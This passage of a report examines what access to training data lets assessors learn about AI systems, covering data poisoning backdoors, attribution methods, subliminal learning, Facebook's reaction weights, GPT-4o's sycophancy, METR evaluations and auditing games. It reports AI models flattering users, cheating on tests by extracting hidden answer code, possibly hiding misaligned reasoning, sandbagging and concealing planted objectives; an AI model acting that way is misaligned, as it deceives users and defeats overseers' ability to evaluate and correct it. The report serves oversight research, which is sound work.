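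The Israel Defense Forces rejected the officers' account. They said they did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it did not produce a list of people the military could attack. The two accounts contradict each other on whether any such training took place, and no outsider has had the access needed to settle the question.

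The accounts of these cases come from leaks and anonymous sources, so they are poor evidence of how military systems usually work. But in both cases, the fact that mattered most to critics fits in one sentence, which an inspector could have reported to a court or a parliamentary committee without revealing anyone's identity.

### Security reasons to look at the data

Armed forces also have their own reasons to examine training data. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The result may not hold for commercial models, which are much larger, or for more useful attacks, since this backdoor only made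 the models produce nonsense. But armed forces can't assume that a huge training set will make an enemy's malicious documents harmless.

A force that knows nothing about its supplier's data therefore can't rule out tampering, and even full access wouldn't let it do so, since a random sample would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. But provenance records would show which parts came from sources that strangers could edit, and whether anyone had altered the files after the developer collected them. This is one reason the British Ministry of Defence requires its staff to document provenance.

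The Pentagon has adopted a similar idea for a narrower purpose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, their versions and the significant data sets they used. The Pentagon compares this record to a software bill of materials, a list of components that engineers use to check whether their product contains a faulty part. The rules do not apply to AI systems in general, but it would be odd for a military to want such a record for its code and not for a program that selects targets.

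Lawyers who review weapons may need information about training too. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policies. A reviewer has to consider, among other things, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target.

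What a missile that identifies its own targets will recognise depends partly on its training data. Suppose its developer trained it on photographs of tanks in open desert, and an army wants to use it in towns. Good results in desert tests would not show whether it confuses tanks with bulldozers or fire engines. A reviewer who knew that the training data included no towns could ask for more tests or restrict where the army uses the missile. The reviewer needs a reliable account of what the photographs covered and how the developer labelled them, but usually does not need every photograph.

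A weapon that uses machine learning may need another legal review after retraining. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons says that states should also review weapons they have modified. Retraining can change how a weapon behaves while leaving its casing, explosive and most of its code unchanged. Unless the reviewer learns of changes to the data or training procedure, the army may rely on legal advice about a version it no longer uses.

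Reviewers are also under pressure to assess weapons quickly. A Pentagon announcement on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that legal reviews should generally finish within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the "necessary information", which it does not define. Ten days may be enough if that information includes a good record of the training. If reviewers first have to ask the supplier where its data came from, they will need the answer before the 10 days begin.

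### Four questions for a refusal

A government or supplier that refuses access on security grounds should be able to say what harm it fears, which material would cause it, who would have to see that material for the harm to happen, and how long the danger will last.

A classification stamp is not enough to justify withholding training data, because it may show only that an official was cautious or that nobody has looked at the file for years. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the US Deputy Secretary of War wrote on 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications". In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force had mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification.

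For the launcher program, the air force could say that its training pictures would reveal what its satellites can do. That justifies withholding the pictures from the public and most of the supplier's staff, but not from a cleared inspector, and it does not justify refusing to tell the crew that the pictures contain almost no snow. If the enemy could exploit this gap, the air force can keep it from the public until it has retrained the program.

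The answers may differ considerably for another system. A hazardous set of virus measurements might have to stay with a few specialists for decades. A supplier that won't tell a ministry where it got the web pages in its training data may be worried about competitors or copyright lawsuits. If the supplier cannot name a security harm, the ministry should treat the refusal as commercial.

The question about time is probably the easiest to neglect, because an agency has little reason to reopen an old decision. It could set a review date when it refuses access, and bring the review forward if the satellite is retired or the secret becomes public. The United States declassified the launch-site photograph in 2022, three years after Trump made it public.

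## How far training data explains a model's behaviour

When an air force withholds its training pictures, how much an inspector loses depends on how much the pictures would have explained. People who want compulsory access usually assume that training data explain much of what a model does, while people who would rather test the finished model expect the data to explain less. IBM claims in *Inaccessible training data risk for AI* that explanations produced without the training data are limited and more likely to be incorrect, but gives no evidence.

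In some recent experiments, researchers tried to trace a model's outputs back to particular training examples. In others, models learned behaviour that nobody would have expected from reading their training data.

### What it means for an example to explain an output

A training example helps to explain an output if the output would have been different without it. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, describe this as the question behind most attribution methods. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug, and its training data include a leaflet with the same wrong dose. Despite the match, the leaflet helps to explain the error only if the chatbot would have got the dose right without it.

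The direct way to find out is to remove the leaflet, train the model again and ask the same question. This gives an exact answer if everything else stays the same, including the random choices made in training. If those choices change too, the new model may answer differently because of model multiplicity. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, therefore distinguish the leaflet's average effect across many retrained models from its effect on this particular chatbot, which is measured by keeping the random choices fixed. An investigator usually wants to know the effect on the particular chatbot.

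Removing each training example in turn and retraining the model is impractical for large language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Testing every document this way would take about 3.2 billion training runs. If each run took only an hour, doing them one after another would take about 365,000 years.

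Removing examples one at a time can also miss the cause. If a thousand web pages give the same wrong dose, removing any one of them from the training data will probably not correct the chatbot, so no single page will appear to be the cause. Deliberate tampering can be missed in the same way. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt a model. If an attacker planted 500, removing any one of them would make almost no difference, although together they would be the whole cause. An investigator therefore has to consider groups of examples, but even 300 examples can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe.

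### The influence function

The influence function, a method from statistics, estimates without retraining how removing a training example would affect the model. Each example is given a weight, normally 1, that controls how much it counts in training, and setting the weight to 0 removes the example. The method calculates the effect of lowering the weight very slightly, then extends that result in a straight line to 0.

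Training looks for the parameters θ that make the total weighted error as small as possible. Each example i pulls the parameters in some direction. Its gradient gᵢ describes this pull by showing how the error on that example changes as each parameter changes. At the lowest point of the total error, the pulls cancel out:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ = 0

If the weight of one example changes a little, the pulls no longer cancel, and the parameters move until they do. How far they move depends on the curvature of the total error, written H and known as the Hessian. If the error rises steeply on every side, the parameters barely move. If it rises gently, they move further. Differentiating the equation above with respect to wᵢ gives

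gᵢ + H × (change in θ per unit of weight) = 0

so the parameters change by −H⁻¹gᵢ per unit of weight. Removing the example takes away one unit, so the estimated change in the parameters is +H⁻¹gᵢ. To get the change in a particular output, the analyst multiplies this by q, which shows how that output responds to each parameter. The estimate is therefore q · H⁻¹gᵢ.

A very simple model shows how this works. It has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training labels are 2, 4 and 12, and the error on each label y is ½(θ − y)². The total error is lowest when θ is the average of the labels, so the trained model predicts 6.

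The gradient of the error on the label 12 is θ − 12, which is −6. Each of the three labels adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 3. The output is θ itself, so q is 1. The estimated effect of removing the label 12 is therefore 1 × ⅓ × (−6) = −2, which would lower the prediction from 6 to 4. The actual change is −3, because the prediction without that label is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3.

The error comes from treating the prediction as a linear function of the label's weight. If the label 12 has weight w, the model predicts (6 + 12w) / (2 + w). When w is 1, the prediction changes at a rate of 2 per unit of weight, and the influence function uses that rate all the way down to 0. The true rate rises to 4.5 as w falls to 0, because each further cut removes a larger share of the remaining total weight. The estimate is very accurate for small changes. If w falls to 0.9, the estimate is 5.8 and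 the true prediction is about 5.79.

With more labels, removing one changes the average less, and the straight-line estimate of that change is more accurate. For an average of 1,000 labels, the estimate is within 0.1% of the true change. The estimate becomes inaccurate again if the analyst removes a large share of the data. With 1,000 copies of each of the three labels, removing every 12 still lowers the prediction by 3, but the influence estimates for those labels add up to 2.

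Averaging is an unusually easy case, because the error has only one lowest point and training reaches it exactly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train them until the error stops falling, and the error may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so that H⁻¹ is misleading or does not exist. Researchers usually adjust the curvature until the formula works, but then the result no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. They also have to approximate H for large models, because it has a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters.

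### Other ways to trace an output

Another approach is to retrain the model on many random parts of the data and learn to predict its output from the examples included. In the case of the three labels, training on 2 and 4 gives a prediction of 3, training on 2 and 12 gives 7, and training on 4 and 12 gives 8. Scores of 1 for the label 2, 2 for the label 4 and 6 for the label 12 add up to these predictions. The scores apply only to training sets of about the same size, because for all three labels they add up to 9, while the model predicts 6. In practice, researchers fit the scores by regression. According to Cheng and colleagues, one such method, datamodels, involves training more than 100,000 networks. That makes it impractical for large language models but a good standard for checking other methods on small ones.

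Gradient tracing uses copies of the model that the developer saves during training. For each copy, an analyst estimates how much a small training step on a particular training example would have raised the likelihood of the output, then adds up the results. Cheng and colleagues consider this computationally demanding, and note that the total has no clear connection to what would happen if the model were trained without the example.

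Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, is more exact. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate how the final output depends on the weight of each example. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, a single calculation can be used to predict the output after training on any subset of the data. The prediction is still a linear approximation, but it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum of the loss.

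Text matching looks for the model's words in the training data, without considering how training works. OLMoTrace, a tool by Liu and colleagues, finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer. The search is fast because it uses an index that sorts the training text alphabetically from every starting point, so the tool doesn't have to read through the text itself.

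The methods also differ in the access they need:

| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on parts of the data | Data and full training procedure | Possibly more than 100,000 training runs |
| Influence functions | Data and final parameters | Processing all the data once, then storing or recalculating the gradients |
| Gradient tracing | Data and copies saved during training | Processing the data once for each copy |
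| MAGIC | Data, their order, the starting parameters and full training procedure | 3 to 5 training runs for each output |
| Text matching (OLMoTrace) | Data | Building and storing an index |

All of these methods need the training data, so someone who has downloaded an open-weight model but has no access to that data can't use them. A developer could run them for an outside auditor without sharing the data.

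### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers check attribution methods in two main ways, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They retrain models on parts of the data and see whether the method predicted the results, or they test whether the method ranks examples already known to support an answer above the rest.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by retraining a model many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training data, and comparing its error on test examples with the error MAGIC predicted. They scored the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the results in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image-recognition network and 0.97 on the fine-tuning of a language model with two billion parameters. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image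 network and did no better than chance on the language model.

This is strong evidence that the effect of training data is predictable in principle, even for neural networks. But the predictions became less accurate as the team removed more of the data, up to 20%, as one would expect of a straight-line approximation. The method also works only if small changes to the weights have smooth effects, which often means adjusting the training procedure beforehand. An investigator who gets a finished model from someone else can't make that adjustment. Each answer to be explained also needs a separate calculation.

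Methods that use fewer computing resources can handle larger models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress and store the training examples' gradients, so that an analyst can run many queries without recalculating the gradients. They applied this to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. In the most accurate setting, the store took up about 1.3 terabytes and the program answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes, not counting the time to build the store.

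The answers were much rougher than MAGIC's. On a language model small enough for Li and colleagues to retrain on parts of the data, their method scored 0.34. An older influence method scored 0.39 but took 20 hours for a batch of 487 queries, while theirs took less than five minutes. Comparing the model's internal activity on different texts, a common way to find similar examples, scored only 0.01. Examples can therefore produce similar activity in the model without having affected the output.

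Li and colleagues also measured the effect of removing single examples. From a task with 1,024 training examples, they removed 50 one at a time and repeated each test with 50 different seeds. The correlation between estimated and real effects was about 0.40. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the estimates would rank the more influential of two examples first about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful for deciding which examples to look at first, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute about blame.

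Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model was too expensive, so the team used weaker checks. They gave the model one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the answer became. The score was 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for examples chosen by an earlier method. They also had another language model rate how relevant the top-ranked example was to each answer, and the average was 2.9 out of 5. Neither check shows how the model would have answered if it had been trained without those examples.

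The 3.8 million fine-tuning examples are also few compared with the data used in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues estimated that storing compressed gradients for 60 billion pretraining sequences would take about a petabyte, and that calculating them would take about as much computation as training the model again. In mid-2024 they thought accurate and efficient attribution for the leading models was two to five years away. Li and colleagues still leave tests at pretraining scale to future work.

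### Looking for sentences that taught a known lesson

An experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues most closely resembles the problem an investigator faces. They trained language models on text that contained a certain kind of sentence, then trained others on the same text without those sentences. They kept the questions that only the first models answered correctly, so they knew which sentences the correct answers depended on. Then they tested whether influence functions could identify those sentences.

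The first tests covered grammar rules, such as that "There are few cars" is correct but "There are all cars" is not, and that a boy hurts "himself", not "herself". The influence methods compared the correct sentence with the incorrect one and picked the ten training sentences that most favoured the correct version. For sentences with "there are", up to 86% of those picked were of the right kind. The best result was 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for words like "himself". A simple search for shared words found the "himself" sentences every time, but it did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

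A low score does not necessarily mean that the method failed, because the model also learned something related from many of the other sentences. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". An investigator looking for one clear source may instead find hundreds of sentences that each helped a little.

Facts were harder. At most 35% of the sentences picked mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and the figure for models trained on Wikipedia was 26%. With one of the better methods, two-thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked high partly because the team's scoring gave extra weight to names in very short texts.

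The facts were also difficult to remove. The Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the text offered reasonable support right. The team deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of one of these 660 facts, along with many that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model. The new model got 261 of them wrong but still got roughly 400 right. Some of those may have been lucky or educated guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. The new model also got about 160 facts right that the first had got wrong, perhaps because the deletions had made some wrong answers less likely. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can help a model choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

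These models were small by present standards, trained on no more than 5.6 billion tokens, and the team trained each with only one seed. Results for larger models are not much more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed a language model's data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a company accused of training on a faulty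 database could try four methods and publish only the result that ranks the database lowest. An assessor can guard against this by choosing the methods before anyone runs them.

Claims based on text matching are more modest and much easier to check. OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. If it reports a match, anyone with access to the data can open the document and see the phrase. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

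OLMoTrace can also miss a source that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point scale for ranking the true source, because each changed name interrupted the match.

### Lessons that are invisible in the data

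Attribution means starting with an output and looking for its causes. An inspector who reads the data before anything has gone wrong must instead predict what the model will learn from it, which is difficult because harmless-looking examples can teach a model something unexpected.

One example is subliminal learning, first reported in 2025, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may name the teacher's.

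In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before fine-tuning. An inspector could have read every number in the fine-tuning data without finding any reference to wolves. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) say in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard auditing of the data would not detect the signal.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The wolf preference was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. When the team left these out of the test, the student mentioned wolves only 13% of the time. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and one family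 of models showed no effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that researchers see the effect most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model, though recent work has found transfer between different models when the questions cover a wide range of subjects.

These experiments show why an inspector needs more than the examples. A love of wolves is harmless, though, and the experiments don't show how often worse traits spread this way in commercial training. A record of which model wrote the numbers, and with what instructions, would have revealed the source of the trait at once. Such records matter because developers often train on other models' output, as Agaram's developers did. Access to the student model may also help. Hadley and Gultepe found that the gradients of such data correlated with the bias they had given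 the teacher, which might lead to a test that inspectors can use.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The training examples may look bad, but their effects spread far beyond their subject. An inspector who finds a few thousand bad answers on one subject might reasonably expect trouble with that subject and not think to test the model on unrelated ones.

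Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The fine-tuning examples therefore explain only part of the model's behaviour. The same examples might damage one model more than another, so an inspector also needs access to the model from before fine-tuning.

Corrupted documents are visible in principle, but there may be very few of them. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and found that 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They also found that in fine-tuning, the number of corrupted examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

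If ordinary documents were about as long as the 250 malicious documents, an inspector sampling the largest model's training data at random would have to read about 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250. Automatic filters could do better if the malicious documents contained obvious nonsense, as these did, but a more careful attacker might avoid that.

In a related test, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data and found that the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the corrupted examples had been mixed into training. Two models with the same 250 documents in their data might therefore behave differently, and an inspector who found the documents would still have to test the model.

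### What this means for operators and assessors

Training data are a good place for an operator to look for possible causes of an error. If a hospital's chatbot gives an outdated dose and the developer offers a tool for searching the data, a pharmacist can find out in seconds whether any pages contain that dose, and perhaps where they came from. To confirm that those pages caused the error, the developer would have to retrain the model without any of them, which is realistic for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

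Many operators have only their own fine-tuning data. Influence scores can mislead them, because some example always ranks highest, even if the real cause lies in data the operator has never seen. A simpler first check is to test the model as it was before fine-tuning. For example, if a hospital's model gives an outdated dose and already did so before the hospital fine-tuned it, the hospital's examples did not introduce the error.

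The data are more useful to an assessor looking for gaps. Attribution methods are of little help here because they rank only the examples that are present. Counting and searching work better, as comparing pneumonia rates by hospital did in the X-ray study. An assessor who finds no pictures of snow in a training set, for example, knows to test the model on such pictures next.

The assessor still has to test the model, because a model can sometimes do things despite gaps in its training data. The Wikipedia model got hundreds of facts right without being trained on the sentences that stated them most directly. For the same reason, a developer cannot show that its model lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject just by filtering that subject from the data. Filtering makes the claim more plausible, but only tests of the model can show how well the filtering worked.

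Reading the training data helps an assessor least when the goal is to confirm that a model learned nothing harmful. Finding harmful material is a good reason to investigate, but finding none proves little, because lists of numbers can pass on a preference and 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Provenance records and tests of the finished model can catch some of what a reader would miss, but even together they can miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody has guessed.

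## What assessors find with and without access to training

Attribution methods start with a single output, but assessors more often want to know what caused a pattern of behavior, such as a chatbot flattering people or a news feed filling up with angry posts. In three well-documented cases, outsiders could see at least part of the problem, but most of the evidence about its cause was inside the company.

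### Five points for an angry face

In 2017 Facebook began to count an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" five times as much as a like when ranking posts in its News Feed, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook saw a reaction as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression, because reacting took more effort than liking.

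Some Facebook employees saw the risk early. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes one who warned that the feed might show more controversial posts than agreeable ones. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. Cen and Alur date this finding to 2019, while *How Facebook Fills the Feed* dates it to 2018. A whistleblower made it public in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led Facebook to justify the weighting or abandon it.

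Without inside information, an auditor could have set up test accounts and recorded which posts ranked highest. That might have shown that angry posts did well, but such posts also attract comments and shares, so the auditor could not easily have established that the weight was responsible.

An auditor who knew the weight could have asked the same question as the worried employee, but would have needed more information to answer it. The weight applied to every reaction, and the American magazine Reason points out that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. Someone who knew only the weight might have predicted that it would fill the feed with posts people loved, such as wedding photos. Facebook also used other weights, and at one time favoured live video by a factor of up to 600. Its researchers could find the problem only by comparing the reactions to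 posts with what the posts contained.

They could also change the weight and watch what happened. Such content spread less when Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji, which it eventually cut to zero. This is much better evidence of a cause than the original correlation.

The case is simpler than most because the weight, although Cen and Alur treat it as part of an objective function, was a number that somebody at Facebook had chosen and could look up. A chatbot's tendency to flatter people, by contrast, does not come from any single number.

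### Why GPT-4o began to flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The software developer Simon Willison called the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the second, which he compared to an engineer's report on a system failure.

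That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the problem worse in some cases.

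Anyone with black-box access could have found the flattery by showing the model bad business plans and counting how often it praised them. Outsiders could also have suspected that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which every user can see, contributed to it. But outsiders did not know whether OpenAI used the ratings as a reward, how much weight they had, or what else had changed in the same update.

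OpenAI knew all of this and still released the model. Its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged flattery, but the company had no pre-release test for it. An outside assessor could have noticed this gap by comparing a list of OpenAI's tests with those principles, without seeing any training data. This is the kind of finding Casper and colleagues hope to gain from outside-the-box access.

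OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change may have played a part. It does not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so even the insiders' account lacks the kind of test that Zech and colleagues ran on their pneumonia detectors.

### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI published a fuller investigation of a less serious problem. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and by even more with GPT-5.4.

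The first clue was in the usage figures. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Outsiders could have found this pattern by asking each personality the same questions and counting the mentions. They would probably have attributed the pattern to the instructions that told the Nerdy version to be playful, and OpenAI agrees that these were part of the explanation.

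But the instructions could not explain why goblins also became more common without them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. To explain this, OpenAI's staff used three kinds of evidence that outsiders did not have:

- They compared answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem, in 76.2% of the data sets they checked.
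- They tracked how often the words appeared as training went on. As mentions rose under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them.
- They searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the words. OpenAI sometimes reuses a model's own answers as training examples, so a rewarded habit can return as data.

Nobody could have guessed from OpenAI's public description of the training that it included a reward for playful metaphors. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. Outsiders did find some evidence of the problem in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The day before OpenAI published its explanation, Ethan Mollick, an academic, posted about a newly added line on goblins, from which he inferred that the model would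 otherwise mention them a lot. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reproduces his post.

Reading the fine-tuning examples would have helped an inspector only if they already suspected that mentions of goblins were a problem, because one "little goblin" in an answer looks harmless. The reward scores were more revealing because they showed what training encouraged. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data, but the evidence for the cause, though strong, is incomplete because OpenAI has not reported how a model trained after those changes behaves.

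Companies also choose which investigations to publish, and publishing one about goblins does them little harm. These cases show that insiders can sometimes trace a model's habit to its source, but not how often they try and fail.

### Why evaluators ask whether reasoning was graded

Evaluators may need to know about the training procedure even when they aren't looking for the cause of a problem, because it affects how they should interpret their results. Many recent models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and an evaluator who reads it may find the model planning to cheat. METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, used simple checks of this kind to catch models cheating in its tests, and reports that the models cheated even though they knew users would not want them to (METR, 2025).

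Suppose a developer sees the same thing and starts to penalise any reasoning that mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. In an invented example, a model cheats on 10% of tasks and admits it in its reasoning in 90% of those cases. If its reasoning doesn't mention cheating, there is about a 1% chance that it cheated. If the penalty reduces admissions to 20% and the model cheats as often as before, the chance rises to about 8%. An evaluator can't tell from the reasoning whether the developer used such a penalty, and has to ask how the model was trained.

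In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent questioned medical models to identify biases that had been deliberately planted in them. The agent's success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned its bias. Training that discourages a model from mentioning a bias could therefore make the bias much harder to find by questioning.

METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 relied partly on statements from OpenAI about the pressures in the model's training. The exact wording of METR's "assurance checklist" is not public. Sato, a METR staff member, says METR redacted it from the published report and that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

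The next report reveals more. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, METR published a summary of what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI said, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide or disguise misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results
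- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically.

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. The second does not rule out indirect pressure. For example, a reward that applies only to final answers might still change how the model reasons before it answers.

An honest developer can also be mistaken about its own rewards. OpenAI did not know that it was rewarding goblins until its staff compared the scores. An assessor with access to the reward signals could check the claim about reasoning in the same way, by testing whether reasoning that admits to cheating scores lower than reasoning that does not. The assessor would then have evidence rather than only the developer's promise, and would need far less access than a search through the pretraining data requires.

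Evaluators got more information in 2026. For its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the final model, another version of it, the unedited chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. The published list includes no training data.

The model cheated more in METR's tests than any public model METR had run in the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

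METR was nevertheless reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report it, OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Two models could therefore produce equally clean test results even though one deserves much more trust because of how its developer trained it.

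OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. One conclusion, reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running in secret on a small scale. METR would have had little chance of reaching that conclusion from the public products alone, but the private information it describes mainly concerned what the models could do and how the companies used them.

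### The auditing game

None of this measures how much access changes what assessors find. To measure that, researchers need a system with a known flaw and auditors with different levels of access. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask teams to find it without telling them what it is.

The best-known example, described here from two later papers, is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how answers are scored, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that looked for it found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that a team with the model's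 weights, or parameters, and its training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

This result is weak evidence about the effect of access to training data, though people who want compulsory access can reasonably cite it. Only one team had black-box access, and it may have been less skilful or less lucky than the others. If access made no difference and exactly one of four equally good teams failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team.

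The successful team had both the data, which could suggest what to look for, and the weights, which could help confirm it. To separate their effects, the game would have needed to give the data and the weights to different teams.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent was significantly better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning data than methods that only questioned the model. An assessor with both versions of a model may therefore learn something about the fine-tuning data without seeing it, at least if the data covered a narrow subject.

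How much auditors gain from more than black-box access also depends on what they are looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another 2025 auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They put each behaviour into four versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, making 56 models.

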